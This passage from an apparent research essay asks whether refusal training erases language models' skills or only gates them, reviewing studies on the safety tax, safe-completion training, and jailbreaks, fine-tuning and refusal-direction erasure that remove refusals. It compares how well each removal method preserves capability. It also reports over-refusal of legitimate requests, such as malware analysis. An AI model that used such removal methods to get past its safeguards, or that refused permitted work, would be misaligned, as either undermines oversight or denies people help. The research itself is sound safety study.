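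Huang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse, separately on each of two datasets, with five passes over 1,000 examples. Every DirectRefusal example has the same one-sentence chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about the request before the answer.

After DirectRefusal, the model gave harmful answers to only 0.8 per cent of the questions, but its average on the reasoning tests fell to 32.49 per cent, below that of the chat model it came from. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, fell from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent. After SafeChain, the average was 56.31 per cent, but harmful answers fell only to 30.8 per cent.

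They ran the same comparison on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model and measure | Before refusal training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, GPQA | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 |
| s1.1-32B, harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
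| DeepSeek32B, GPQA | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 |
| DeepSeek32B, harmful answers | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO32B, GPQA | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 |
| LIMO32B, harmful answers | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Every model lost some accuracy under both datasets, which is the best evidence here for the general-skill claim. If these are real losses of competence, the gating account is false for these models and this kind of training.

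The size of the loss depends heavily on the training data. DeepSeek32B lost only one point after SafeChain, and Huang and colleagues suspect this is because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model, so the model had to change little to imitate it. LIMO32B lost eight points after SafeChain and became no safer, so its loss wasn't caused by learning to refuse. The more likely cause is training on 1,000 examples written in a style other than its own. Huang and colleagues did not test this by giving the model the same amount of training on harmless examples in the same style.

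A defender of the gating account can also question whether DirectRefusal destroyed any ability to reason. It taught models that depend on long chains of thought to think for one sentence. If they carried that habit over to mathematics, they would get problems wrong that they could still solve by thinking for longer. Hasty wrong answers are still failed attempts, so competence did fall, but a reminder to think longer might reverse the loss. Some of the wrong answers may not have been attempts at all, since the study reports accuracy but not how often the retrained models refused the test questions or cut their answers short.

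Huang and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning. They point out that the losses might not appear with it, and quote DeepSeek's description of its second stage of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve harmlessness while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". But ordinary chat models trained with reinforcement learning have lost skills too. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that RLHF reduced performance at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that later remedies reduced the loss but did not quite eliminate it. RLHF usually trains for helpfulness and tone as well as refusal, so the loss can't all be attributed to refusal training.

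Researchers have since proposed many remedies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while training the rest for refusal. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better balance of safety and skill, so DirectRefusal's brevity may not fully explain the damage it does.

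### What the wording of refusals changes

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) report no comparable loss from safety training on a different kind of model. They started from four pretrained models and trained each on 1,024 ordinary instructions mixed with 256 harmful requests. For the harmful requests, some models learned from a bare refusal statement, some from an explanation of why the request was harmful with no statement of refusal, and some from both.

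The wording had a large effect on willingness to answer. Models trained on both parts tended to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39 per cent of one set of such questions when trained on both parts and 71 per cent when trained on explanations alone. Both versions complied with 2 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests.

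Skill hardly changed across the three conditions. Averaged over six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, science questions and arithmetic, Llama scored between 53.25 and 54.08 per cent, and Mistral 7B between 46.23 and 47.70. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. Explanations alone gave Llama its worst score on general knowledge and Mistral its best, which looks like noise rather than an effect of the wording.

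This fits the gating account, because a change that nearly doubled how often the model answered innocent questions barely changed its competence. But it doesn't test the safety tax, because all three versions had safety training and the capability comparison includes no version trained on the ordinary instructions alone. If safety training had taken five points off every version, whatever the wording, these scores would look the same.

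Kim and Kim's recipe also differs from Huang and colleagues' in ways that could protect skill. It included four ordinary examples for every harmful one, so the model was still rewarded for useful answers while it learned to refuse, whereas Huang and colleagues trained a finished reasoning model on safety examples only. Kim and Kim's benchmarks also mostly ask for short answers, without the long chains of thought that DirectRefusal taught the reasoning models to skip. The two studies are compatible if the safety tax falls mainly on long reasoning, or mainly on models that see no ordinary examples while they learn to refuse.

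### Training the content of the answer

Neither study measures skill at the tasks a model learns to decline. Huang and colleagues print one suggestive example. They asked s1.1-32B for the "f-word" in Spanish, which their dataset treats as a harmful question, and it worked out a correct answer. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but concluded that Spanish has no such word. They think weaker reasoning may be the cause. But this is one reply to one question, and a model that has learned caution might also reject a correct answer it could have given.

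The targeted-skill claim is most plausible for a newer kind of training that grades what an answer contains instead of whether the model answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the version OpenAI used for GPT-5 in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They criticize refusal training for making the model judge the user. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. o3 answered fully when the question was phrased neutrally but refused when it was phrased a little more suspiciously, although both versions asked for the same information.

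In safe-completion training, the model learns to choose among three responses: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A second stage of reinforcement learning then scores each answer for helpfulness *h* and safety *s*, both between 0 and 1, and gives the reward

*r = h × s*

A complete set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a safe general overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. So the model learns to be as useful as it can while staying safe. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

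Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Reviewers rated it safe in 90 per cent of cases, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30 per cent.

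When the safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers were less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 per cent of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version carried moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3. These two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but the matched pair differed in the same direction on the broader set of prompts.

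Both accounts can explain the milder failures. The model may still know the most dangerous details but leave them out even when it misjudges a request, as the gating account holds, or training may have weakened its grasp of them, as the coupling account holds. Its answers do less harm in either case, and the reward doesn't distinguish the two because it depends only on the prompt and the final answer.

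GPT-5's reasoning about the fireworks question looks more like withholding. The model noted that the user wanted highly actionable instructions, and decided to offer general safety information without specific numbers. To leave out the right details, it had to recognise which ones were dangerous. This is still gating, but it removes details from the answer instead of blocking the whole answer. However, recognising which figures to omit takes less skill than working them out, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5 could work them out.

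A model can give similar answers without any change to its weights. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, that pushes a model's activations towards safe content for a given type of request as it runs. So a model that gives such answers hasn't necessarily lost any skill.

Safe-completion makes competence harder to measure. Unlike a stock refusal, a safe general answer changes with the details of the request, so an evaluator using Harding and Sharadin's test could easily count it as a poor attempt. Measured competence would then fall even though the model had forgotten nothing. The equation *score = w × c* also assumes that a model either tries or doesn't, but a safe-completion model may try hard at some parts of a task and deliberately leave out others.

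The coupling account still has a better case with safe-completion training than with stock refusals. *ALTSTEER* reports a common criticism that refusal-centred training often instils a surface habit of refusing. Safe-completion training grades the entire answer, so it has more opportunity to alter how the model puts together an explanation in chemistry or biology. It is an open question whether it has done so, and whether the change would survive retraining the model to answer in full.

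### Overlap and loss of function

The gating account's best reply to the studies of shared parts is that two abilities can use the same parts of a network without either getting worse. Ponkshe and colleagues found that mathematics training and harmful training act along many of the same directions, but this doesn't imply that learning algebra makes a model worse at writing threats. A network has a limited number of neurons and has to reuse them for nearly everything. In the two-neuron example, refusal and reasoning overlapped completely, yet shifting towards refusal did not impair reasoning. Showing a loss requires measuring the skill. When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction, scores for general knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed the same.

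Supporters of the coupling account can accept all of this and still object that training doesn't work like the shift in that example. Someone who adds 2 to both neurons has chosen a direction that leaves reasoning intact. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way makes the desired outputs more likely, and a dataset of 1,000 refusals contains no penalty for forgetting algebra. If refusal had its own component, even careless training might do no damage elsewhere. Because refusal shares its parts with other skills, the damage depends on how carefully the model is trained, which would explain why s1.1-32B lost an average of 31 points with one dataset and seven with another. The remedies also support this account, because they work by protecting the skill, for instance by freezing the weights it needs.

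Developers have no reason to protect a model's skill at dangerous tasks. They can mix algebra problems into refusal training to keep algebra intact, but they won't mix in well-executed attack plans, and safe-completion training doesn't reward a complete one. If the overlap between refusal and skill does cause a loss of skill, the coupling account implies that the loss should appear first in the tasks the model declines, where ordinary benchmarks can't detect it. This argument suggests where to look for a loss but isn't evidence that one exists. Most of what a model needs to write an exploit is general programming skill, which developers do protect, so refusal training could damage only the part of the task that has no harmless use.

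## What each account predicts about removal, restoration and transfer

The gating and coupling accounts make different predictions about what happens when somebody changes a safety-trained model: removes its refusals, retrains a suppressed skill, puts refusals back, or trains it on something else. The predictions follow from the formula for a model's score,

*s = w × c*

in which refusal training changes only willingness, *w*, on the gating account, and competence, *c*, as well on the coupling account.

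### Splitting a score into willingness and competence

The product has a direct precedent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, graded answers to forbidden requests by asking a second language model whether the first had refused, and how specific and convincing its answer was. With each rating converted to a number between 0 and 1, the grade is

*score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2*

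A refusal gets 0, as does a willing answer with nothing usable in it. Many earlier graders counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which measures *w*, not *s*. When Souly and colleagues compared graders with human raters, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated the harmfulness of answers by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while their own grader overstated it by 0.01. But their grader rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it's correct, so a fluent wrong answer can still get a good grade for competence.

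Estimates of *w* and *c* depend on how the evaluator classifies answers that are neither refusals nor proper attempts, and there can be many of them. In tests reported in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna gave harmful answers to 2.7 per cent of direct harmful requests and explicitly refused 46 per cent. About half of the requests got neither response. If the model tried and failed on all of these, *w* is 0.54 and *c* is 0.05. If it quietly declined them all, *w* is 0.027 and *c* is 1. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a safety judge had marked as not harmful, and classed 40 per cent as genuine refusals. Another 51.5 per cent either declined because of the language or failed to produce anything usable.

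Measures of *w* for agents, models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools, have a similar problem. The "attempted rate" in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) counts a task as attempted if the agent goes ahead without an explicit refusal in at least one of three runs. An agent that had a 50 per cent chance of refusing on each run would have an expected attempted rate of 87.5 per cent. The predictions below assume that the evaluator uses a sensible rule for what counts as an attempt and applies the same rule to every model.

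### Removal

Let *c*(base) be the baseline model's competence at some set of tasks, *c*(safe) the safety-trained model's, and *c*(removed) the refusal-removed model's. Suppose refusal training multiplies competence by a factor *k*, and the removal method then multiplies it by a factor *d*. The recovered fraction *f* is

*f = c(removed) / c(base) = k × d*

On the gating account, *k* is 1, so the recovered fraction *f* equals *d*. A harmless removal method would give an *f* of 1, and any shortfall is damage caused by removal. On the coupling account, in its usual form, *k* is below 1, so *f* stays below 1 even when the method does no harm. Nobody can observe *c*(safe) on tasks the model always declines, so an experiment can measure the product of *k* and *d* but not either factor separately.

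In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) define the "tax" as the share of the baseline model's success that is lost after a jailbreak gets past the refusals, so the recovered fraction is 1 minus the tax. They count only the questions the jailbroken model answered, which keeps *w* out of the calculation, but they measure the baseline on all the questions. If a refusal-removed model answers mostly the easy ones, its recovered fraction will come out too high. A fair comparison would use the baseline's success on those same questions.

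Even a single recovered fraction limits how much skill refusal training can have destroyed. If removal never adds skill, *d* is at most 1, so *k* is at least *f*. A recovered fraction of 0.9 then means that refusal training destroyed at most a tenth of the skill. Trying several methods and keeping the highest fraction tightens this limit. Nikolić and colleagues similarly argue that no method of getting past refusals could restore skill that alignment had destroyed, so the near-complete recovery under their best methods means that alignment caused at most a small loss.

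This argument fails when the removal method includes further training on correct answers. That training can reteach the model what it lost, which pushes *d* above 1 and hides a real loss. With methods that don't reteach, gating predicts that the recovered fraction will rise towards 1 as the methods get gentler, while coupling predicts that it will level off at *k*.

### Restoration

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, give a small example of how a skill could be intact but hidden. A model that can count how often the letter *a* appears in a string is trained to count *b* instead, on strings in which *b* always outnumbers *a* by the same amount. The model can succeed by counting *a* as before and adding a constant. Anyone testing it on *a* would conclude that it had forgotten how to count *a*, although it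 still does so to get its answer. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper" and contrast it with deletion, where the model loses the skill and would have to relearn it.

On the gating account, refusal is a wrapper of this kind. The model could work out an answer, but a late step replaces it with a refusal. Retraining only has to undo that step, and because the step covers many tasks, undoing it for some should restore the others. If a model has stopped performing in ten areas of chemistry and is retrained on five, the other five should recover too. On the coupling account, the five retrained areas would improve at the ordinary speed of learning and the rest would stay poor.

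Relearning speed alone is a weak test, since a partly damaged skill may also return faster than a new one forms. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, argue that nobody knows how many training steps it should take to recover hidden information or to relearn removed information. Their test instead uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They apply a method meant to make the model forget all of these facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Any accuracy above chance on the untrained fifth must come from information that was still in the weights after unlearning.

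They then divide by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This cancels the small gain that retraining can give any model, for instance through practice with the question format. The result resembles the recovered fraction but has a stricter denominator.

A still stricter version uses training text unrelated to the suppressed subject, which is even less likely to teach it. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that suppressed biology knowledge came back after this kind of training, mostly within 100 steps. But both studies concern methods meant to erase knowledge, and refusal training isn't meant to do that.

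The test works less well for skills than for facts. Practising on half of a set of software bugs teaches techniques that help with the other half, so the coupling account also predicts improvement on the untrained half. The remedy is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill and measure how much of the improvement it shows.

Researchers can restore refusal as well as remove it, which gives a further prediction. On the gating account, a model could go through refusal training and removal any number of times without losing skill. If it solves 80 per cent of some tasks before refusal training, it should solve 80 per cent after a harmless removal, and 80 per cent again after refusal is restored and removed once more. On the coupling account, the first round of refusal training might lower the score to 72 per cent, and a second round might lower it further. But the second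 round may have no effect if the first has already done the damage, so an unchanged score after the second round is weaker evidence for gating than an unchanged score after the first.

### Transfer

If competence is goal-neutral, a model uses the same programming skill for permitted and refused tasks. If a developer improves a safety-trained model's ordinary programming without changing its refusals, its score on exploit writing stays near zero because *w* stays near zero. The gating account predicts that when somebody later removes the refusals, the improvement will immediately carry over to exploit writing, without any training on exploits.

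Many supporters of coupling would also expect some of this transfer. If refusal training damaged only the part of exploit writing that has no harmless use, better programming would still improve the rest. A useful test is therefore to compare the refusal-trained model with the baseline model after giving both the same programming training. Gating predicts equal gains on the refused tasks, while coupling allows the refusal-trained model to gain less.

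The coupling account also predicts that changing the computations behind a refused skill will disturb permitted skills that share them, especially the most closely related ones. For example, training a model to refuse help with attacks on computer networks should harm its network defence more than its translation. Huang and colleagues found that mathematics scores fell, which is a loss on a permitted task, but they didn't compare closely related skills with distant ones.

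A model can score lower on a permitted task without losing competence, because it may have started to refuse the task. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), safety training raised a small reasoning model's refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6 to 41.2 per cent with one method and to 36.4 per cent with another. At the higher rate, *w* falls from 0.984 to 0.588, which would cut a score by 40 per cent even if *c* did not change. The test prompts sound dangerous, so the effect on plain mathematics would be far smaller, but near relatives of refused tasks also sound dangerous. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 34.3 per cent of legitimate requests for malware analysis and 43.8 per cent of requests to harden a system against attack. Coupling predicts the largest loss of skill on the same tasks where gating predicts the largest spillover of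 refusal, so an experiment has to count refusals on those tasks with particular care.

*SAVeR²* sets the safety tax to zero whenever a model's reasoning improves, which suits a developer who only wants to limit losses. But an average over many models would show a positive tax even if refusal training had no effect and scores only varied by a point or two between runs, because the definition counts drops and ignores rises. A test of the coupling account should use the plain difference between scores before and after refusal training, which can also show a gain in skill.

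| What somebody does | Gating account | Coupling account |
|---|---|---|
| Removes refusal and tests the refused tasks | Recovered fraction near 1, less removal damage | Recovered fraction below 1 even with a harmless method |
| Tries ever gentler removal methods | Recovered fraction climbs towards 1 | It levels off at a lower value |
| Retrains part of a suppressed skill | The untrained part returns too, after very little training | The untrained part stays weak and the model has to relearn it |
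| Restores refusal, then removes it again | Competence unchanged | Competence may fall again |
| Improves a related permitted skill, then removes refusal | Refused tasks gain as much as the baseline model's would | Refused tasks may gain less |
| Compares permitted tasks before and after refusal training | Only willingness can fall | Competence shifts, most of all on close relatives of refused tasks |

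### A worked example

Suppose a baseline model solves 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, then declines them all after refusal training. Once the refusals are removed, it attempts every task and solves 60 per cent. The recovered fraction is 60 / 80 = 0.75, so a quarter of the skill is missing, but these figures don't show whether refusal training or the removal method caused the loss.

Permitted tasks help here because researchers can test the safety-trained model on them both before and after the removal. Suppose it attempts every task in a set of ordinary programming tasks both times, solving 75 per cent before and 67.5 per cent after. The removal method has multiplied its competence by 67.5 / 75 = 0.9.

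If the method did equal damage on the hacking tasks, the 60 per cent is nine-tenths of what the safety-trained model could have scored if it had tried. Its hidden competence was therefore 60 / 0.9 = 66.7 per cent. Removal damage accounts for 6.7 of the 20 missing points, and coupling accounts for the other 13.3. In the notation above, *d* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.83.

That conclusion depends on the method having damaged hacking and programming equally. The table shows how to interpret the same measurements if the method harmed hacking more or less than programming.

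| Removal damage on hacking tasks | Corrected competence | Points left to coupling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| 5% of skill | 63.2% | 16.8 |
| 10% (same as programming) | 66.7% | 13.3 |
| 15% | 70.6% | 9.4 |
| 20% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
| 25% | 80.0% | 0 |

If removal itself reduced the hacking skill by a quarter, the gating account explains the whole result. Damage does vary between tasks by about this much in practice. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that prompts designed to get past refusals lowered Claude models' scores by 21.8 per cent on a reasoning-heavy test and 12 per cent on a test of recall. If the permitted tasks are mostly recall and the refused ones mostly reasoning, a correction based on the permitted tasks will be too small, and damage from the removal method will be wrongly attributed to coupling.

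The permitted comparison must also start from the safety-trained model. Suppose the baseline model had solved 84 per cent of the programming tasks, so that refusal training had lowered the score by nine points. Dividing 67.5 by 84 would give a factor of 0.80 and a corrected competence of 74.7 per cent, leaving only 5.3 points to attribute to coupling. This correction would count a general loss from refusal training as removal damage, and so hide part of the coupling effect it was meant to find.

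### Equal on which scale?

"Equal damage" is ambiguous. The example assumed that removal takes the same proportion of each skill. If removal instead takes the same number of points from each, the corrected competence is 60 + 7.5 = 67.5 per cent, leaving 12.5 points. If it changes the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by the same factor, the corrected competence is 68.4 per cent, leaving 11.6 points.

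Economists meet this problem when they compare how an outcome changes in a group that a policy affects and in one that it doesn't. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) work out when the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed equally still holds after a change of scale. The assumption often holds for wages, for example, but not for the logarithm of wages. They show that yes-or-no outcomes are an exception. The exception covers relabelling the two outcomes of a single trial, such as a model passing or failing a test, but not switching from success rates to their logarithms or odds, which is the choice here.

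If two conditions fall by different amounts while staying in the same order, some other scale will make the falls equal, though no scale will if the order reverses. In psychology this point goes back to Geoff Loftus in 1978, and *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) surveys how the field has responded to it.

The invented example is of the safe kind. The hacking score falls from 80 to 60, while the programming score falls from 75 to 67.5. The second range lies entirely within the first, so the hacking fall is larger on any scale that keeps scores in order. The corrected competence is always below 75, which leaves at least five points to coupling under any definition of equal damage.

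With other numbers, the choice of scale can change the conclusion. Suppose removing refusal lowers the score on permitted tasks from 95 to 85.5 per cent, and on the harder refused tasks the baseline model scores 30 per cent and the refusal-removed model 20 per cent. If removal lowers both scores by the same proportion, the corrected competence is 22.2 per cent, which leaves 7.8 points to be explained by coupling. If it lowers both by the same number of points, the corrected figure is 29.5 per cent, which leaves almost nothing. If it lowers the odds of success by the same proportion, the figure is 44.6 per cent, which would suggest that refusal training made the model much better at hacking. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, an article on how psychologists interpret such differences, warns of this problem for scores near the floor or ceiling of their scale. Choosing permitted tasks about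 as hard as the refused ones makes the choice of scale matter little.

Even well-matched tasks don't show what caused a gap in performance. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, compare ordinary models with versions that other people have altered to refuse less, and they warn that the altering may have changed more than refusal. They attribute a gap on security tasks to safety training only if four conditions hold: the altered version succeeds more often, the ordinary model refuses or holds back more, the ordinary model does worse at steps the security work itself requires, and non-security programming tasks show no comparable gap.

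The last condition is a sound guard against mistaking a generally better model for a less inhibited one. It also rules out the general-skill version of coupling in advance, since a model that refusal training had made worse at everything would show the gap on ordinary programming too. A study that fails this condition has not found an effect specific to security, but refusal training may still have reduced the model's general competence.

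### Mixed cases

Refusal training could leave a model's skills intact and still change its general habits of conduct, such as honesty or caution. There is some reason to expect these habits to change together. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses "emergent misalignment", in which training on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others. Training refusals in or out could have a similarly broad effect.

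In this case every skill test would support gating. The recovered fraction would be near 1 and suppressed skills would return quickly. But the refusal-removed model might also flatter users more or stop warning them about mistakes. If a test also scores such conduct, as TruthfulQA does, the change in character would lower *c*. Evaluators can distinguish this from a loss of skill by grading the model's knowledge and behaviour separately. Someone assessing the danger of a stolen model would then look mainly at the knowledge grade, while someone deploying a helpful-only model would need both.

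Gating could also hold in some domains and fail in others. Suppose refusal training leaves nine areas of skill untouched and halves the tenth. The average recovered fraction is 0.95, which looks like gating with a little removal damage. If the tenth area is weapons biology, the average hides the loss in the domain that matters most. Studies therefore need to report the recovered fraction for each domain.

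Nikolić and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to decline mathematics questions, which it then did 95.5 per cent of the time. This set-up is convenient because the answers are easy to check and the baseline model is available. But the training only taught the model to refuse questions on one harmless topic, which is close to a bare gate by design. Training that grades the content of answers about weapons might affect skill quite differently.

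Orgad and colleagues' main experiment suggests that the boundaries between domains may not follow subject matter. They found weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary ones, and set them to zero. Removing between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of a model's weights greatly reduced its harmful answers, even under prompts that normally get past refusals, and barely changed most other scores. Weights found using malware requests also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm. So if refusal training weakens one harmful skill, it may also weaken others with no obvious connection to it.

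These harmful-answer weights were easier to separate from ordinary skills in safety-trained models than in pretrained ones. Orgad and colleagues think that alignment training gathers them together, though they acknowledge that its effect is hard to tell from that of extra training in general. If they are right, neither account describes the result well, because refusal training would have rearranged the mechanisms behind harmful answers, as the coupling account holds, but might have left the quality of those answers intact, as the gating account holds. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, and a little retraining on harmful answers largely restored the suppressed ability.

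Such a rearrangement would also undermine the assumption in the worked example. If harmful answers depend on a small cluster of weights that ordinary tasks hardly use, a crude removal method could badly damage hacking skill while barely affecting programming. The permitted tasks would show little removal damage, so the correction would attribute most of the loss to refusal training.

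## Removing refusal from models that answer questions

The worked example depended on *d*, the factor by which a removal method changes a model's competence, which it estimated from permitted tasks. Several research groups have directly measured the damage from removing refusal in models that answer a question in a single reply. Some methods did no damage, while others destroyed more than nine-tenths of a skill in models whose refusals came from the same source, so refusal training can't explain the difference in damage.

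### Refusals taught on purpose

Calculating what fraction of a skill has been recovered requires a baseline model, which developers seldom publish. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by adding refusals themselves to finished Llama 3.1 chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They first measured the models' accuracy on 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 biology questions from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The 70-billion-weight model scored 93.9 per cent in mathematics and 79.2 per cent in biology. They then made the models refuse one subject or the other, either with a standing instruction in the prompt or, for the two smaller models, with further training on questions paired with refusals.

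The study tested eight ways of getting past the refusals, nearly all of which changed only the prompt. When a standing instruction caused the refusals, a second instruction cancelling it restored the 70-billion-parameter model's full accuracy in both subjects. Fine-tuning and one other kind of prompt also preserved most of the accuracy. But some methods that rewrite the request lost up to 92 per cent of the baseline accuracy in mathematics, which would take a model from 93.9 per cent to below 8. Methods that got the model to answer equally often could differ widely in how many of those answers were right.

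One method recovered nearly everything, so *k*, the effect of learning to refuse, must be close to 1. The 92 per cent loss must therefore come from *d*, the effect of the removal method.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested subjects that the models were still willing to discuss. The smallest model scored 83.6 per cent on questions about the humanities and social sciences before it was trained to refuse mathematics, and 84.6 afterwards. A copy trained to refuse biology went from 88.5 to 87.0 per cent on easy competition mathematics. A standing instruction to refuse biology, which changes no weights, raised the same score to 91.2, so a drop of 1.5 points is well within the normal variation of such tests. These before-and-after comparisons directly test the general-skill version of coupling, and they show no evidence for it. The result contrasts sharply with the collapse of s1.1-32B after 1,000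 short refusals, perhaps because Nikolić's models weren't relying on long chains of thought that the training could cut short.

Only the models retrained to refuse can support the gating account of refusal training, because a model that refuses on instruction keeps its original weights and so was certain to keep its skill. The direct way to undo the retrained models' refusal was further training on questions paired with correct answers. This further training is unlikely to have rebuilt school mathematics from nothing, but it could have repaired a small loss unnoticed.

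The taught refusals may also be shallower than real ones, because a model can learn them by recognising a subject and producing a stock sentence. Real safety training teaches the model to distinguish allowed from forbidden requests within one subject. The model must then attend to the details an answer would need, so the training has more opportunity to alter the skill. On the other hand, Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse a whole subject, which real safety training never does, and even this did not affect neighbouring skills.

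### A commercial model's own refusals

Nikolić and colleagues tested refusals that a developer had trained, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They rewrote the school problems to be about bombs or drug smuggling without changing the arithmetic. Haiku refused 92.8 per cent of these problems. As a control, they also rewrote the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those that Haiku solved in this harmless version, in case the rewriting had spoiled the question.

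Several kinds of prompt then got Haiku to answer, two of them in over 99 per cent of cases, but its accuracy was up to 26 per cent lower than on the unicorn version. In the harmless version of one problem, the model correctly worked out that one worker earns 20 kilograms of cargo more than another after 20 shipments. In the smuggling version, once prompted past its refusal, it divided the shipments wrongly among the pay rates and answered 7.

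The refusal was genuine this time, but the skill being tested was arithmetic, which safety training doesn't aim to weaken. The test therefore shows that a model can refuse to use a skill that is still mostly intact. It can't show whether a model keeps its skill at the tasks that safety training teaches it to refuse. The 26 per cent may not come from safety training, because the prompts that got past the refusal also changed what the model had to read.

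Zhu and colleagues isolated that last effect by testing 28 such prompts on newer Claude models. They compared each safety-trained model's accuracy on harmless biology questions with and without the prompt. The model had refusal training in both conditions, so its effect cancels out. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7 per cent. They counted unanswered questions as wrong, so some of the loss could be refusals.

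Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for more capable models; the 405-billion-weight Llama lost about as much as the smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues tested later models and kept the best result from ten ways of asking each question, which may explain part of the difference. If removal damage does shrink as models improve, a shortfall on refused tasks becomes easier to interpret, because the removal method can account for less of it.

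### Training refusal out and erasing it

The two main kinds of change to the weights are further training and an edit that permanently stops the model from writing to its refusal direction. The edit is the weight-based version of the erasure that Arditi and colleagues tested. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) applied both to six models: three ordinary chat models and a reasoning model related to each. Halloran measured refusal on 323 harmful requests and general ability on seven tests of common sense, science, general knowledge and instruction-following. The ability columns give the average percentage of its original score that each model lost.

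| Model | Refusal rate before | After training | After erasure | Ability lost, training | Ability lost, erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4 | 24.6 | 38.7 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2 | 34.8 | 70.6 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.4 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 14.3 | 1.1 |
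| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 39.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

Removing refusal by training lowered the models' general ability by 13.4 per cent on average, compared with 2.2 per cent for erasure. Both methods started from the same safety-trained models, so the gap comes from the removal method. Much of the loss from training was on a single test, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 79.9 to 30.9 per cent on that test and from 68.3 to 58.1 on general knowledge. Researchers who removed refusal only by training could easily mistake this damage for harm from safety training.

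It would be easy to make that mistake with one of Halloran's cybersecurity results. He gave the models 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and used another model to judge whether each reply would help. After training, the Qwen3 reasoning model refused far fewer harmful requests, but the share of cyberattack requests it helped with fell from 80.5 to 60.1 per cent. After erasure, the share was 81.9 per cent, so the model had the skill all along.

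Erasure harmed two of the reasoning models more than it harmed any chat model. Their losses were mostly on science questions, where both fell about nine points on the easier of two tests. The Qwen3 reasoning model still refused 70.6 per cent of harmful requests after the edit, but it lost 5.4 per cent of its general ability. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) similarly reports that erasing the refusal direction in four reasoning models lowered their scores on hard mathematics, science and logic in all but two of the comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 per cent of the original score. The paper attributes these losses to a partial entanglement of refusal and general ability.

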